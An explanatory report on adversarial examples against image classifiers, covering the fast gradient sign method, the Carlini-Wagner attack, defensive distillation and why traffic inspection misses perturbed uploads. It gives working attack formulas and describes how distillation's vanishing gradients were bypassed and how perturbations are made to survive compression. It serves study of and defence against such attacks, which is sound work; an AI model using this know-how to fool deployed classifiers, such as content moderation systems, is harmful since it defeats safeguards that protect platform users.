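# Adversarial examples: how small input changes make models misclassify, and why inspecting network traffic does not catch them

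## What a classifier computes, and the path an input takes to reach it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its true class has not changed. The best-known examples are images. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists cases in which models labelled stop signs as speed limit signs and face recognition misidentified people wearing glasses. Researchers have built similar inputs for models that process text, audio, video and computer files.

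Most deployed models run behind the same equipment that protects other web services, such as firewalls, decrypting proxies and filters for known attacks. Whether that equipment can catch an adversarial example depends on what the model computes from its input and what form the input has at each point on its way to the model.

### Scores, loss and gradient

A classifier is a function that takes in numbers and computes one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. For an image, the numbers are brightness values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. An ordinary 8-bit file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software usually divides it by 255 so that the model receives values between 0 and 1. A text classifier first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words)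 and replaces each token with a list of numbers from a table. It then does the same kind of arithmetic as an image classifier.

A toy case shows the rest. Take a picture of three grey pixels with the values 153, 204 and 51, which scale to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2. The classifier has two classes, cat and dog, and computes a single number:

g(x) = 4x₁ − 3x₂ + 2x₃ − 0.3

The label is "cat" if g is positive and "dog" otherwise. Here g is 0.1, so the label is "cat" by a small margin. The decision boundary is the set of pictures for which g is exactly zero. For this classifier, it is a flat plane through the space of all three-pixel pictures. In a large neural network the boundary is a much more complicated surface, but the label still changes where an input crosses it.

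The loss measures how wrong the output is, given the right answer. One common method converts g into a probability of "cat", p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), and uses −ln p as the loss when the picture is a cat. For the toy picture, p is about 0.52 and the loss is about 0.64. Training a classifier means adjusting its weights (the 4, the −3 and so on) until the average loss over many labelled pictures is low. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to increase the loss.

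To do that efficiently, the attacker needs the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes when each input value alone changes slightly. For a linear classifier like this one, the gradient of g is the weights, (4, −3, 2). The loss rises as g falls, so the attacker darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the second. Changing each by 8 levels, to 145, 212 and 43, lowers g to −0.18. The label is now "dog" and the loss is 0.79.

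The direction of each change matters a great deal. If the attacker darkens all three pixels by the same 8 levels, g ends at 0.006 and the model still classifies the picture as a cat. The fast gradient sign method, the attack behind the field's most famous picture, consists of moving every value by an equal step in whichever direction raises the loss. In a neural network the slopes are harder to work out by hand, but the chain rule gives them, layer by layer from the output back to the pixels, and the software that trains networks already does this calculation.

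People were evading classifiers well before deep learning, mostly to get spam delivered. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) worked out which changes would get a message past a filter with the least effort, given a spammer who knew how the filter worked. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, showed that a spammer who could only submit test messages could still find a disguise that took at most twice the minimum effort, if every word was equally hard to change. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) used gradients to evade nonlinear classifiers as well, including neural networks that screened PDF files for malware.

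That last step settled a dispute about whether nonlinearity protects a classifier. According to Biggio and Roli (2017) in *Wild Patterns*, another group attacked a nonlinear PDF detector in 2013, got only 0.025% of their malicious files through, and guessed that the nonlinearity itself gave protection. The figure was low because their attack suited linear classifiers. When the same group tried the gradient attack, nonlinear detectors proved vulnerable too.

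### The definition, and how to measure a small change

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the definition in its usual form. For an input x whose correct class is c\*, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a list of changes to add to x, that meets two conditions:

argmax_c p(c | x + δ) ≠ c\*  and  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The first condition is that the classifier assigns the highest probability to a wrong class when given the altered input. The second is that the size of the perturbation does not exceed ε, the perturbation budget. The altered input must also remain a valid image, so every pixel value must be between 0 and 255.

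The double bars stand for a norm, a way of boiling a long list of changes down to one size. Three norms recur in this literature:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single value.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add them up, take the root.
- L0 is the number of values that changed at all, however far they moved. (Strictly it is not a norm, but everyone calls it one.)

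The choice of distance measure affects which pixels the attacker changes and by how much. Under an L∞ budget, moving all three pixels by 3 levels each is enough to turn the toy cat into a dog. Under an L0 budget of one, the attacker moves only the first pixel, by 7 levels. Biggio and Roli report that on real photographs, L2 and L∞ attacks usually change every pixel a little, which looks like a slight blur. A limit on the plain sum of the changes (L1, a close relative of L0) favours a few large changes, which look like grains of salt and pepper.

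The most common budget is 8/255 in L∞. Salvatore and colleagues call it the usual setting for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may rise or fall by at most 8, about 3% of the range, so a value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. Budgets in different norms can't be compared directly. If every value in a 224 by 224 colour picture changes by the full 8/255, the perturbation's size is about 0.03 in L∞ but about 12 in L2.

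Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation within a fixed budget, measured in a chosen norm. In experiments by Salvatore and colleagues, one ordinary image network had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. Researchers cannot try every perturbation, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. The robust accuracy they report is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a stronger attack could lower it.

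Researchers disagree about what the attacker should aim for within the budget. In the first papers on attacking deep networks, the goal was to find the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Biggio and Roli think this is the wrong test of security. As Biggio and colleagues point out, the defender can undo an attack that barely crosses the boundary by shifting the threshold a little. In the toy case, a change of 3 levels per pixel leaves g at −0.006, which a tiny adjustment would reverse, while 8 levels leave it at −0.18. A serious attacker will use the whole budget, and a serious evaluation should assume so, preferably at several budgets, to show how fast accuracy falls as the budget grows.

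The formula does not check that the true class is unchanged. It assumes that if ε is small, a person would still say the picture shows the same thing. This is usually reasonable for photographs at 8/255. It works badly for text, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts and swapping a single one can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Real attackers may also ignore norms altogether. NIST describes an analysis of 4,600 web-page images that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The analysts found 100 adversarial examples among them, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring, with no optimisation. The norm-bounded definition is popular largely because it makes experiments comparable, but it covers only part of what an attacker might do.

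### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs, which may be full scores or only the winning label. NIST calls anything in between "gray-box", such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. White-box access is often unrealistic for a commercial service, but researchers assume it because it tests the worst case. A defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one who knows less.

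An attacker without the model's weights can still estimate the gradient from many queries, or build a surrogate model, attack it with white-box methods, and rely on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to work on another. Biggio and Roli object to the idea that black-box attackers have "zero knowledge". Anyone attacking an image service knows that the inputs are pixels and has a good idea of what kind of pictures the developers trained it on.

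Attacks also differ in their goals. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong class, so they move the input toward the nearest boundary. In a targeted attack, the model must output a particular wrong class chosen in advance, which may require a larger change to the input. The older security literature used "targeted" to mean an attack aimed at a particular user or set of inputs, so Biggio and Roli prefer "error-specific" for targeted attacks and "error-generic" for untargeted ones. Most papers on images use "targeted" in the newer sense.

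All of these are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes only the inputs to a model that is already trained and in use. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers earlier with the training data or the model itself, so that the finished model has errors built in. Defences against one kind of attack are little evidence that a model can resist the other.

### One upload, from packets to decision

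Suppose an online marketplace uses a classifier to detect banned goods in photographs that sellers upload. A seller perturbs a photograph, saves it as a 100-kilobyte JPEG and uploads it from a phone.

The phone's software first wraps the file in a request that uses HTTP, the protocol of the web. The request begins with lines of text that give its destination and length. Another line, the Content-Type field defined in *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), identifies the contents as an image. The bytes of the file follow.

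The phone encrypts the request before sending it, using TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser's address bar. In an initial handshake, the server proves its identity and the two sides agree on secret keys. The phone then splits the request into records and encrypts each one. According to *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), only the two endpoints can read the data, and nobody in between can change it undetected. The protection against changes also helps the attacker, because a perturbation that might not survive much alteration arrives exactly as sent.

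For a file this size, the encrypted records travel in around seventy packets. Someone watching the network can count and time the packets and read their addresses, but cannot see the picture. TLS does not hide the length of the data, though Rescorla notes that the endpoints can add padding to obscure it. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, from the IETF (the body that publishes the internet's protocol standards), describes a newer extension that aims to make connections to different servers in a group look alike, so an observer may not learn which service the seller is using.

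Many services decrypt requests at a proxy or load balancer on the edge of their own network, then forward them unencrypted toward the machine that runs the model. After decryption, a filter can read the headers, the file name and the bytes of the JPEG. Those bytes are compressed, so they do not list individual pixels, and a perturbed photograph is still a valid JPEG. The filter therefore has little basis for detecting the perturbation.

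Pixel values appear only when the marketplace's own code decodes the file. The code then resizes the picture to the dimensions the model expects and scales the values to between 0 and 1. JPEG compression and resizing can weaken a perturbation, because compression rounds values off and resizing blends neighbouring pixels. A careful attacker therefore designs a perturbation that survives both, or uploads a picture already at the right size in a lossless format. A program running at this point has the full altered picture, but it can't subtract the original to find δ because the seller never sent the original.

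The model turns the pixel values into scores. A final piece of code compares the scores with a threshold and publishes the photograph, blocks it, or sends it to a person for review. If that code receives only the scores, it cannot distinguish a confident mistake from a confident correct answer.

Different fields use several terms for parts of this route differently, which causes confusion; NIST reports "notable differences in terminology" between the communities involved. Transport traffic here means the packets and connections that carry a request, viewed without interpreting their content as input to the model. Traffic inspection means checking packets, connections or decrypted requests against protocol rules, known attack signatures or traffic statistics. The model layer is the part of the system where the trained model turns a decoded input into an output, together with any controls that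 change the model or depend on its computation. NIST similarly separates attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning from attacks on the platform a model runs on.

To a network engineer, "application layer" means the protocols that programs use to communicate, and the IETF's *HTTP/1.1* (2022) describes HTTP as an application-level protocol. Many software developers use the term for the application itself, including the model. This report uses the network engineer's sense. A firewall that "inspects the application layer" reads HTTP requests, which it can do thoroughly without decoding an image or running a model.

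## The panda classified as a gibbon, and why models can be fooled this way

In the best-known adversarial example, a network classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change too small for anyone to see. Researchers at Google published it in 2014, a year after an overlapping group had first shown that deep networks have this weakness. The attack can be written as one line of mathematics. Researchers still disagree about why it works, though experiments have ruled out some of the early guesses.

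### The search that found them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested an assumption that most of computer vision took for granted: if a network classifies a picture correctly, it will also classify every picture very close to it correctly. They wrote the test as an optimisation problem. Given a picture x and a wrong label l, find the perturbation r that solves

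minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

The solution is the nearest valid picture to which the network f gives the label l. For a neural network this is too hard to solve exactly. The condition on the label is also all-or-nothing, so it gives a search no direction to follow. The group replaced it with a smooth penalty:

minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second falls as the network's output approaches the wrong label. The constant c sets their relative weight. For different values of c, the group ran L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine that uses a series of gradients to estimate how the loss curves. They used the box-constrained version, which keeps every pixel within its valid range.

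The search succeeded on every picture tested, in every network. One was AlexNet, whose success in a 2012 competition had made deep learning the usual way to classify photographs. The paper shows several altered photographs that AlexNet wrongly labelled, all as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two brightness levels out of 255.

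Random noise is much less effective at fooling models than adversarial perturbations. On MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, the group added noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits, and accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

They also calculated the most that each layer of AlexNet could enlarge the difference between two inputs. The limit was 2.75 times for the first layer and as high as 11 times for a later one, and the eight limits multiply to nearly 800,000. This is an upper bound, and real differences may grow far less, but it means that nothing in the network's construction stopped a tiny difference at the input from becoming a large one at the output.

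Szegedy and colleagues offered a possible explanation for why a network can do so well on test pictures but fail on nearly identical ones. Adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers: a random draw almost never hits one, yet there is one close to every point. Their own data counted against this idea, because many of the examples also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different pictures. If each network had its own scattered set of adversarial examples, there would be no reason for the same ones to fool other networks.

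### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label, and ∇ₓ J is the gradient with respect to the pixel values. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1. This is the fast gradient sign method, which changed the classification of the three-pixel image from cat to dog. It needs only one gradient calculation, while L-BFGS needs many.

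GoogLeNet, a Google network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, labeled the original image "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The attackers set ε to 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's internal scale is the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. After that change, GoogLeNet labeled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The formula only raises the loss for "panda", so the attackers did not choose "gibbon" as the new label.

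The published figure also shows the pattern of plus and minus signs on its own. It looks like coloured static, and GoogLeNet classified it as "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. So the perturbation has its effect only in combination with the panda image, and is not itself a faint picture of a gibbon that the network can detect and people can't.

Goodfellow and colleagues also ran the method over whole test sets, because one photograph is weak evidence. On MNIST, with ε at 0.25, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A deeper network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is visible, but people can still read the digits easily because they are nearly pure black and white.

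### The linear explanation, with numbers

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks misclassify adversarial examples because they are too linear. Earlier speculation had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

In a linear classifier like the three-pixel one, a perturbation η changes the score by w·η, the sum of each weight times the change to its pixel. Under an L∞ budget of ε, the attacker gets the largest change by matching the sign of every weight (or opposing every one, to lower the score). The total is then

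ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The change to any single pixel never exceeds ε, but the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels.

A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and the picture starts with a score of 2 for its correct class, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. If an attacker changes each value by 2/255, or two brightness levels, each change moves the score by 0.01 × 2/255, or about 0.000078. If all the changes lower the score, the total drop is 150,528 times that, or about 11.8. The score falls from 2 to −9.8, and the probability of the correct class drops below 0.01%.

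If a coin flip decides the direction of each change instead, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The net effect is typically about 388 (the square root of 150,528) times the effect of one change, or 0.03, so the score stays very near 2. Both perturbations change every value by two levels, which a viewer would not notice, but the first moves the score 388 times as far as the random one.

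The attacker in this example doesn't need all of the allowed change, because changing 34% of the values by a single level would bring the score to zero. Random noise would typically have to shift every value by half of the full brightness range to move the score by 2.

This explains why networks tolerate random noise but fail under attack. It also implies that training on noisy pictures will hardly help against attacks, because random noise almost never points in the damaging direction. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network with a random +ε or −ε added to every pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% without the noise.

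Linear classifiers are vulnerable too, as expected. A simple one that distinguished threes from sevens misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of altered ones. For that model the sign method is exact, meaning that no other perturbation within the same L∞ limit increases the loss more.

Engineers design deep networks to behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. A common component, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a network built from these units computes a function made of linear pieces. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a digit along the attack direction by varying ε and plotted the scores of all ten classes. The plots were close to straight lines with a few bends. The correct class scored highest only in a narrow band around the original image, and outside that band the wrong classifications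 stayed the same over wide ranges of ε.

Adversarial examples fill broad regions, so the comparison with rational numbers is wrong. The direction of the change is what matters. This also suggests why one example often fools several models, since networks trained for the same task may learn similar weights and therefore be vulnerable to changes in the same directions.

### Where the linear argument falls short

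In the arithmetic above, every weight is 0.01 regardless of the number of inputs. If training produced smaller weights for larger pictures, the effect could stay the same or vanish. A linear classifier with many inputs is therefore not necessarily fragile.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a task in which a linear classifier can withstand large changes to every pixel. The pictures are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and have 3,072 values each. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, the classifier can separate them perfectly even if an attacker moves every value by 0.9, because small effects add up over thousands of pixels for the defender as well as the attacker. A classifier becomes vulnerable when the evidence it relies on is faint at each pixel compared with what the attacker may change. The linear argument doesn't explain why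 training on photographs should produce such a classifier.

A second gap in the linear explanation is that it doesn't account for the success of stronger attacks. Salvatore and colleagues point out that attacks that take many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one, work better than single-step attacks. If a network were truly linear near a picture, the gradient would be the same everywhere there, and recomputing it would gain nothing.

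Goodfellow and colleagues checked whether a linear classifier makes the same mistakes as a deep network on examples built for the deep network. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A different type of model, which responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern, agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. Linear behaviour therefore accounts for a good share of the errors but, as the researchers acknowledged, not all of them.

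### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such faint changes can change a model's answer because its weights respond to real patterns in the pictures that people do not perceive.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is positive, meaning it tends to indicate the right class. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker alters each picture, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this second test is a non-robust feature. The loss in ordinary training rewards a network for using any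 useful feature, whether that is ears and tails or a faint texture that no person would notice.

In the main experiment, the group picked a target class for each CIFAR-10 training picture and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary trained network output that class. They then stored the altered picture with the target class as its label, so a photograph that anyone would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on this collection, which looks thoroughly mislabelled, and tested it on untouched, correctly labelled pictures.

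The second network got 63.3% of the test pictures right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the normal collection. It had therefore learned something about real cats, which suggests that the perturbations were not just quirks of the first network.

In a harder version of the experiment, every picture of a given class got the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labeled cats. A network that relied on what a person sees in the pictures would then call real dogs cats and score close to zero, but the new network still reached 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the scores were 87.9% for the earlier experiment and 64.4% for the harder one.

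The group also built a training set containing mainly the features used by a network that adversarial training had made robust. For each original picture, they adjusted an unrelated photograph until the robust network's last internal layer responded to it as it had to the original. Ordinary training on these adjusted photographs produced a network with considerable robustness. When they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network instead of the robust one to adjust the photographs, the newly trained network had almost no robustness. The same training method can therefore produce a fragile model or a fairly robust one, depending on the data.

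In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several replies. In one, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the attack leaves faint traces of ordinary, robust features of the target class. When the wrong labels are random, even a faint trace would help the new network. Goh trained a linear classifier on robust features alone, and it scored 23.5% on normal test pictures, so part of the 63.3% probably comes from these traces. With the fixed wrong labels, the same method scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% is therefore more reliable evidence, as Goh accepts.

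Nakkiran built adversarial examples that carry no such useful patterns. The attack had to fool one network while ten others, trained on the same task, kept giving the correct answer. It fooled its target 98.6% of the time, but its pictures fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelling experiment with these pictures, giving each class the label of the next. The network trained on them scored 2.5% on normal test pictures with the correct labels and 75.9% with the shifted labels. Like a person shown the same collection, it had learned to recognise each class by its normal appearance and give it the next class's label.

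Even with the standard attack, Nakkiran's version of the experiment gave a weaker result than the original. At a budget of 8/255 in L∞, the new network gave the true label for 23.7% of test pictures and the shifted label for 40.4%, so it relied more on the visible content. How much a network learns from the perturbations evidently depends on the attack and the budget.

Overfitting can cause the same weakness even when the data has no hidden regularity to exploit, as the black and white squares show. Nakkiran gave 10% of the squares the wrong label and trained a deep network on 10,000 of them until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel value by 0.01 then changed the network's classification of almost every test picture, although the two classes differ by about 2 at every pixel. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network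 was robust.

The original group replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that they never meant to deny that some adversarial examples are bugs. They argued that fixing the bugs won't be enough, because standard attacks also exploit patterns that help a network classify normal pictures. The experiments support this claim, which is much narrower than their original paper's title.

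*Distill*'s contributors mostly accepted calling non-robust features "useful", but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a stricter standard. If these features are as useful as natural ones, a model should be able to learn good general representations of pictures from them alone, and high accuracy on one labelled task does not show that it can.

### The pictures a network accepts as a cat

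Salvatore and colleagues object that the feature-based explanation misses the scale of the problem. They consider every picture a network would confidently assign to a class, including pictures no camera could produce. Goodfellow and colleagues had already seen some evidence of this in 2014, when they fed random noise to a network trained on digits. For 98.35% of the samples, the network gave some digit a probability above one half.

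Salvatore and colleagues define the set for a class as all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%. To draw a sample from the "cat" set, they start with an image of random noise and compute the gradient of the log-probability of "cat" with respect to the pixels. They move the pixels a step in that direction, clip them to the valid range, and repeat until the probability passes 90%. With an ordinary network, the resulting image still looks like noise.

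They then estimated how many dimensions a collection of such samples occupies. Their first measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along the collection's principal directions:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The ratio is 1 if the samples vary along only one direction, and 3,072 if they vary equally in all 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image. The second measure compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to its second nearest, which are almost equal in a set with many dimensions. This method underestimates the number of dimensions unless the number of samples is enormous, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

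| CIFAR-10 | Natural pictures of one class | Ordinary network | Most robust networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | about 10 | about 3,060 | about 250 |
| Nearest-neighbour estimate | about 20 | at least 500 | at least 150 |

The pattern also held for larger pictures. For one class, an ordinary ImageNet network's set had a participation ratio above 130,000, out of a possible 150,528. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures to captions, had similar ratios. Its set for "a photo of a bedroom" was no larger than its set for a string of random letters.

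A set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every picture, so a small change can move a picture into it. Salvatore and colleagues calculated the expected squared distance in a simplified case, between a random point and an ellipsoid of d dimensions in a cube of D dimensions. Each direction in which the ellipsoid is flat adds 1/6 to that distance. For D = 3,072, it falls from about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all of them. The calculation shows the trend but not the size of real attacks, since a limit of 8/255 on the change to each value allows a squared distance of only about 3.

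The test on real networks is more persuasive. The group compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. The more robust the network, the fewer dimensions its sets had and the further they lay from random noise. Even the most robust networks' sets had far more dimensions than natural pictures do, but a few of their samples had become recognisable. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, these were the samples for horse, dog and deer, whose sets had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A network with 43% robust accuracy still produced only noise.

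This is a correlation. None of the 18 networks had been trained to reduce the dimension of these sets, and whatever made some of them robust may have reduced it as a side effect. The comparison with natural pictures, 3,060 against 10, also exaggerates the gap. It compares everything a network accepts with only the photographs people took. A person would also accept a cat photograph with faint static all over it, and pictures like that vary a little in every direction. But nobody sees a cat in pure static, so there is certainly a gap.

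### More pixels, easier attacks

According to theoretical work dating back to 2018, adversarial examples are unavoidable when the input has enough dimensions. In a high-dimensional cube, nearly every point inside a region that fills less than half of the cube lies close to that region's edge. If the pictures of a class are spread out evenly enough, a small change to most of them will therefore be enough to change their label, even with a perfect classifier.

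In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues checked whether real pictures are spread out this way. They fitted a box around the pictures of each class and measured its volume at several resolutions. The volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew. With classes this tightly packed, the theorem's minimum probability of an adversarial example is below zero, so the theorem implies nothing about photographs.

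Attacks still became easier as resolution rose. The group took photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and a set of AI-generated pictures, and reduced each to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so the number of inputs grew 39-fold while the content and task stayed the same. They trained 192 networks, some with defences, and measured the mean squared change per value at which 90% of attacks succeed. From the lowest resolution to the highest, this figure for the most robust network fell about 6-fold on the food pictures and more than 20-fold on the AI-generated ones. The typical change fell from about 4.5 to 1.9 brightness levels on the food pictures, and from about 2.2 to less than 0.5 on the AI-generated ones.

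The linear argument gives reason to expect this direction, because an attacker with more values to adjust can change each of them less. But the total straight-line distance grew, since the squared change per value fell by less than the 39-fold drop that would have kept the distance constant.

The trend also appeared in networks built on CLIP, which resize every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it. Raising the resolution therefore gave the attacker more values to change, but the network still processed the same number. Forcing a particular wrong label was somewhat harder than forcing any wrong label, and the difference shrank as resolution rose.

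The two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on how the number of inputs affects robustness. Salvatore and colleagues say that it is not the deciding factor, and their results support this, because their 18 networks all take 3,072 values but differ enormously in robustness. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the number of inputs matters even for robust networks. Both can be right if the set of pictures a network accepts gains dimensions as the pictures gain pixels, which fits the figure of 130,000 for ImageNet. But Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not measure those sets, and they leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks causes the effect they found.

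All these explanations nonetheless place the weakness in the function that a model has learned. Weights that add up faint changes, patterns that people overlook, memorised errors and oversized sets of accepted pictures are all properties of that function, and they take effect when the model processes decoded pixel values. Suppose someone makes two altered copies of the panda, one with signs from GoogLeNet's gradient and one with signs from coin flips. Every value in both copies differs from the original by one level, so no one can tell them apart by the size of the change. The first copy is dangerous because its changes match GoogLeNet's gradient, and computing that match takes GoogLeNet itself or a model that has learned something similar.

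## Defensive distillation, a defence that failed against a stronger attack

Defensive distillation, introduced in 2015, trains a network so that its gradients are close to zero, which leaves methods like the fast gradient sign attack with little gradient to follow. It nearly stopped an attack that had fooled ordinary networks about nine times in ten. Within a year, two researchers at Berkeley could fool the protected networks every time. The defence had kept older attacks from finding adversarial examples but had not removed them. Many later defences had the same flaw, including several that clean a picture before the model classifies it.

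### Two rounds of training

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a method for compressing large networks into small ones. The last step of most classifiers converts the raw scores z₁, z₂ and so on (also called logits) into probabilities, using the softmax function:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …)

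T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 12, 8 and 4. At T = 1 the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. At T = 20 they are 40%, 33% and 27%. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly but never changes which class comes first.

Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network on the labelled pictures as usual, but at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
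2. Run it on the same pictures at that temperature and record the probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, using those probabilities as the labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network into use.

The recorded probabilities contain more information than a plain label. For example, a badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1". Papernot and colleagues expected a network trained on these probabilities to fit its training pictures less tightly, and so to react less to small changes.

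They tested the defence with an attack that uses the gradient to pick a few pixels and changes those a lot, altering up to 112 values per picture. They tried to make the model misclassify each of 100 MNIST digits and 100 CIFAR-10 photographs as each of the nine wrong classes. Distillation at a temperature of 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on the digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on the photographs. Clean accuracy dropped by at most 1.37 points across all the temperatures they tried.

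With distillation, the average size of the gradients was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, compared with 8 pictures for the ordinary network. The following year, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

### Why the gradients vanished

To support the defence, Papernot and colleagues calculated that raising the temperature makes every slope of a network's output smaller if its scores stay the same. They suggested that the weights would keep this low sensitivity to input changes after the temperature returned to 1, but said this needed more formal analysis.

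But distillation changes the scores, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) pointed out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. During training at T = 100, softmax divides every score by 100, so the network learns to produce scores about 100 times as large. The absolute values of the ten scores added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Once the temperature is back at 1, softmax no longer shrinks these scores, and the top class gets a probability that rounds to 1 in floating-point arithmetic.

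The three-pixel cat classifier shows what this does to an attack. Multiply all of its numbers by 200:

g(x) = 800x₁ − 600x₂ + 400x₃ − 60

The cat picture now scores 20 instead of 0.1. The probability of "cat" is 0.999999998, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The slope of the loss at each pixel is proportional to 1 − p, so the computer returns zero for all three pixels and the attack has no direction to follow. But multiplying by 200 cannot change the sign of g for any picture, so the decision boundary has not moved, and changing each pixel by 3 levels still turns the cat into a dog. An attacker only has to take the gradient of g itself, before its conversion into a probability. That gives (800, −600, 400), the same direction as before.

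A real distilled network has new weights, so its boundary moves somewhat. To check whether it moves away from the pictures, Carlini and Wagner trained digit classifiers at temperatures from 1 to 100. The older attack became less successful as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. With a better attack, the average distance to an adversarial example was almost unrelated to temperature (correlation −0.05).

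Even the older attack worked against distilled networks after small changes. In a short paper from July 2016, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner scaled the scores back down before softmax and made two other minor modifications. The attack then made the network assign the intended wrong class to 96.4% of digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The fast gradient sign method still failed against distilled networks even after this rescaling, and they could not explain why.

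### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Like the first search for adversarial examples, Carlini and Wagner's main attack looks for the smallest perturbation δ that produces a chosen wrong class t, and uses a penalty in place of the condition on the label:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( largest Z(x′)ᵢ with i ≠ t, minus Z(x′)ₜ ; −κ )

Z stands for the scores before softmax. The penalty f is the amount by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds the target class's score. If the target scores 3 and the highest other score is 11, f is 8. With κ set to 0, f reaches its minimum of zero when the two scores are equal, and after that the search can only improve its result by making the perturbation smaller.

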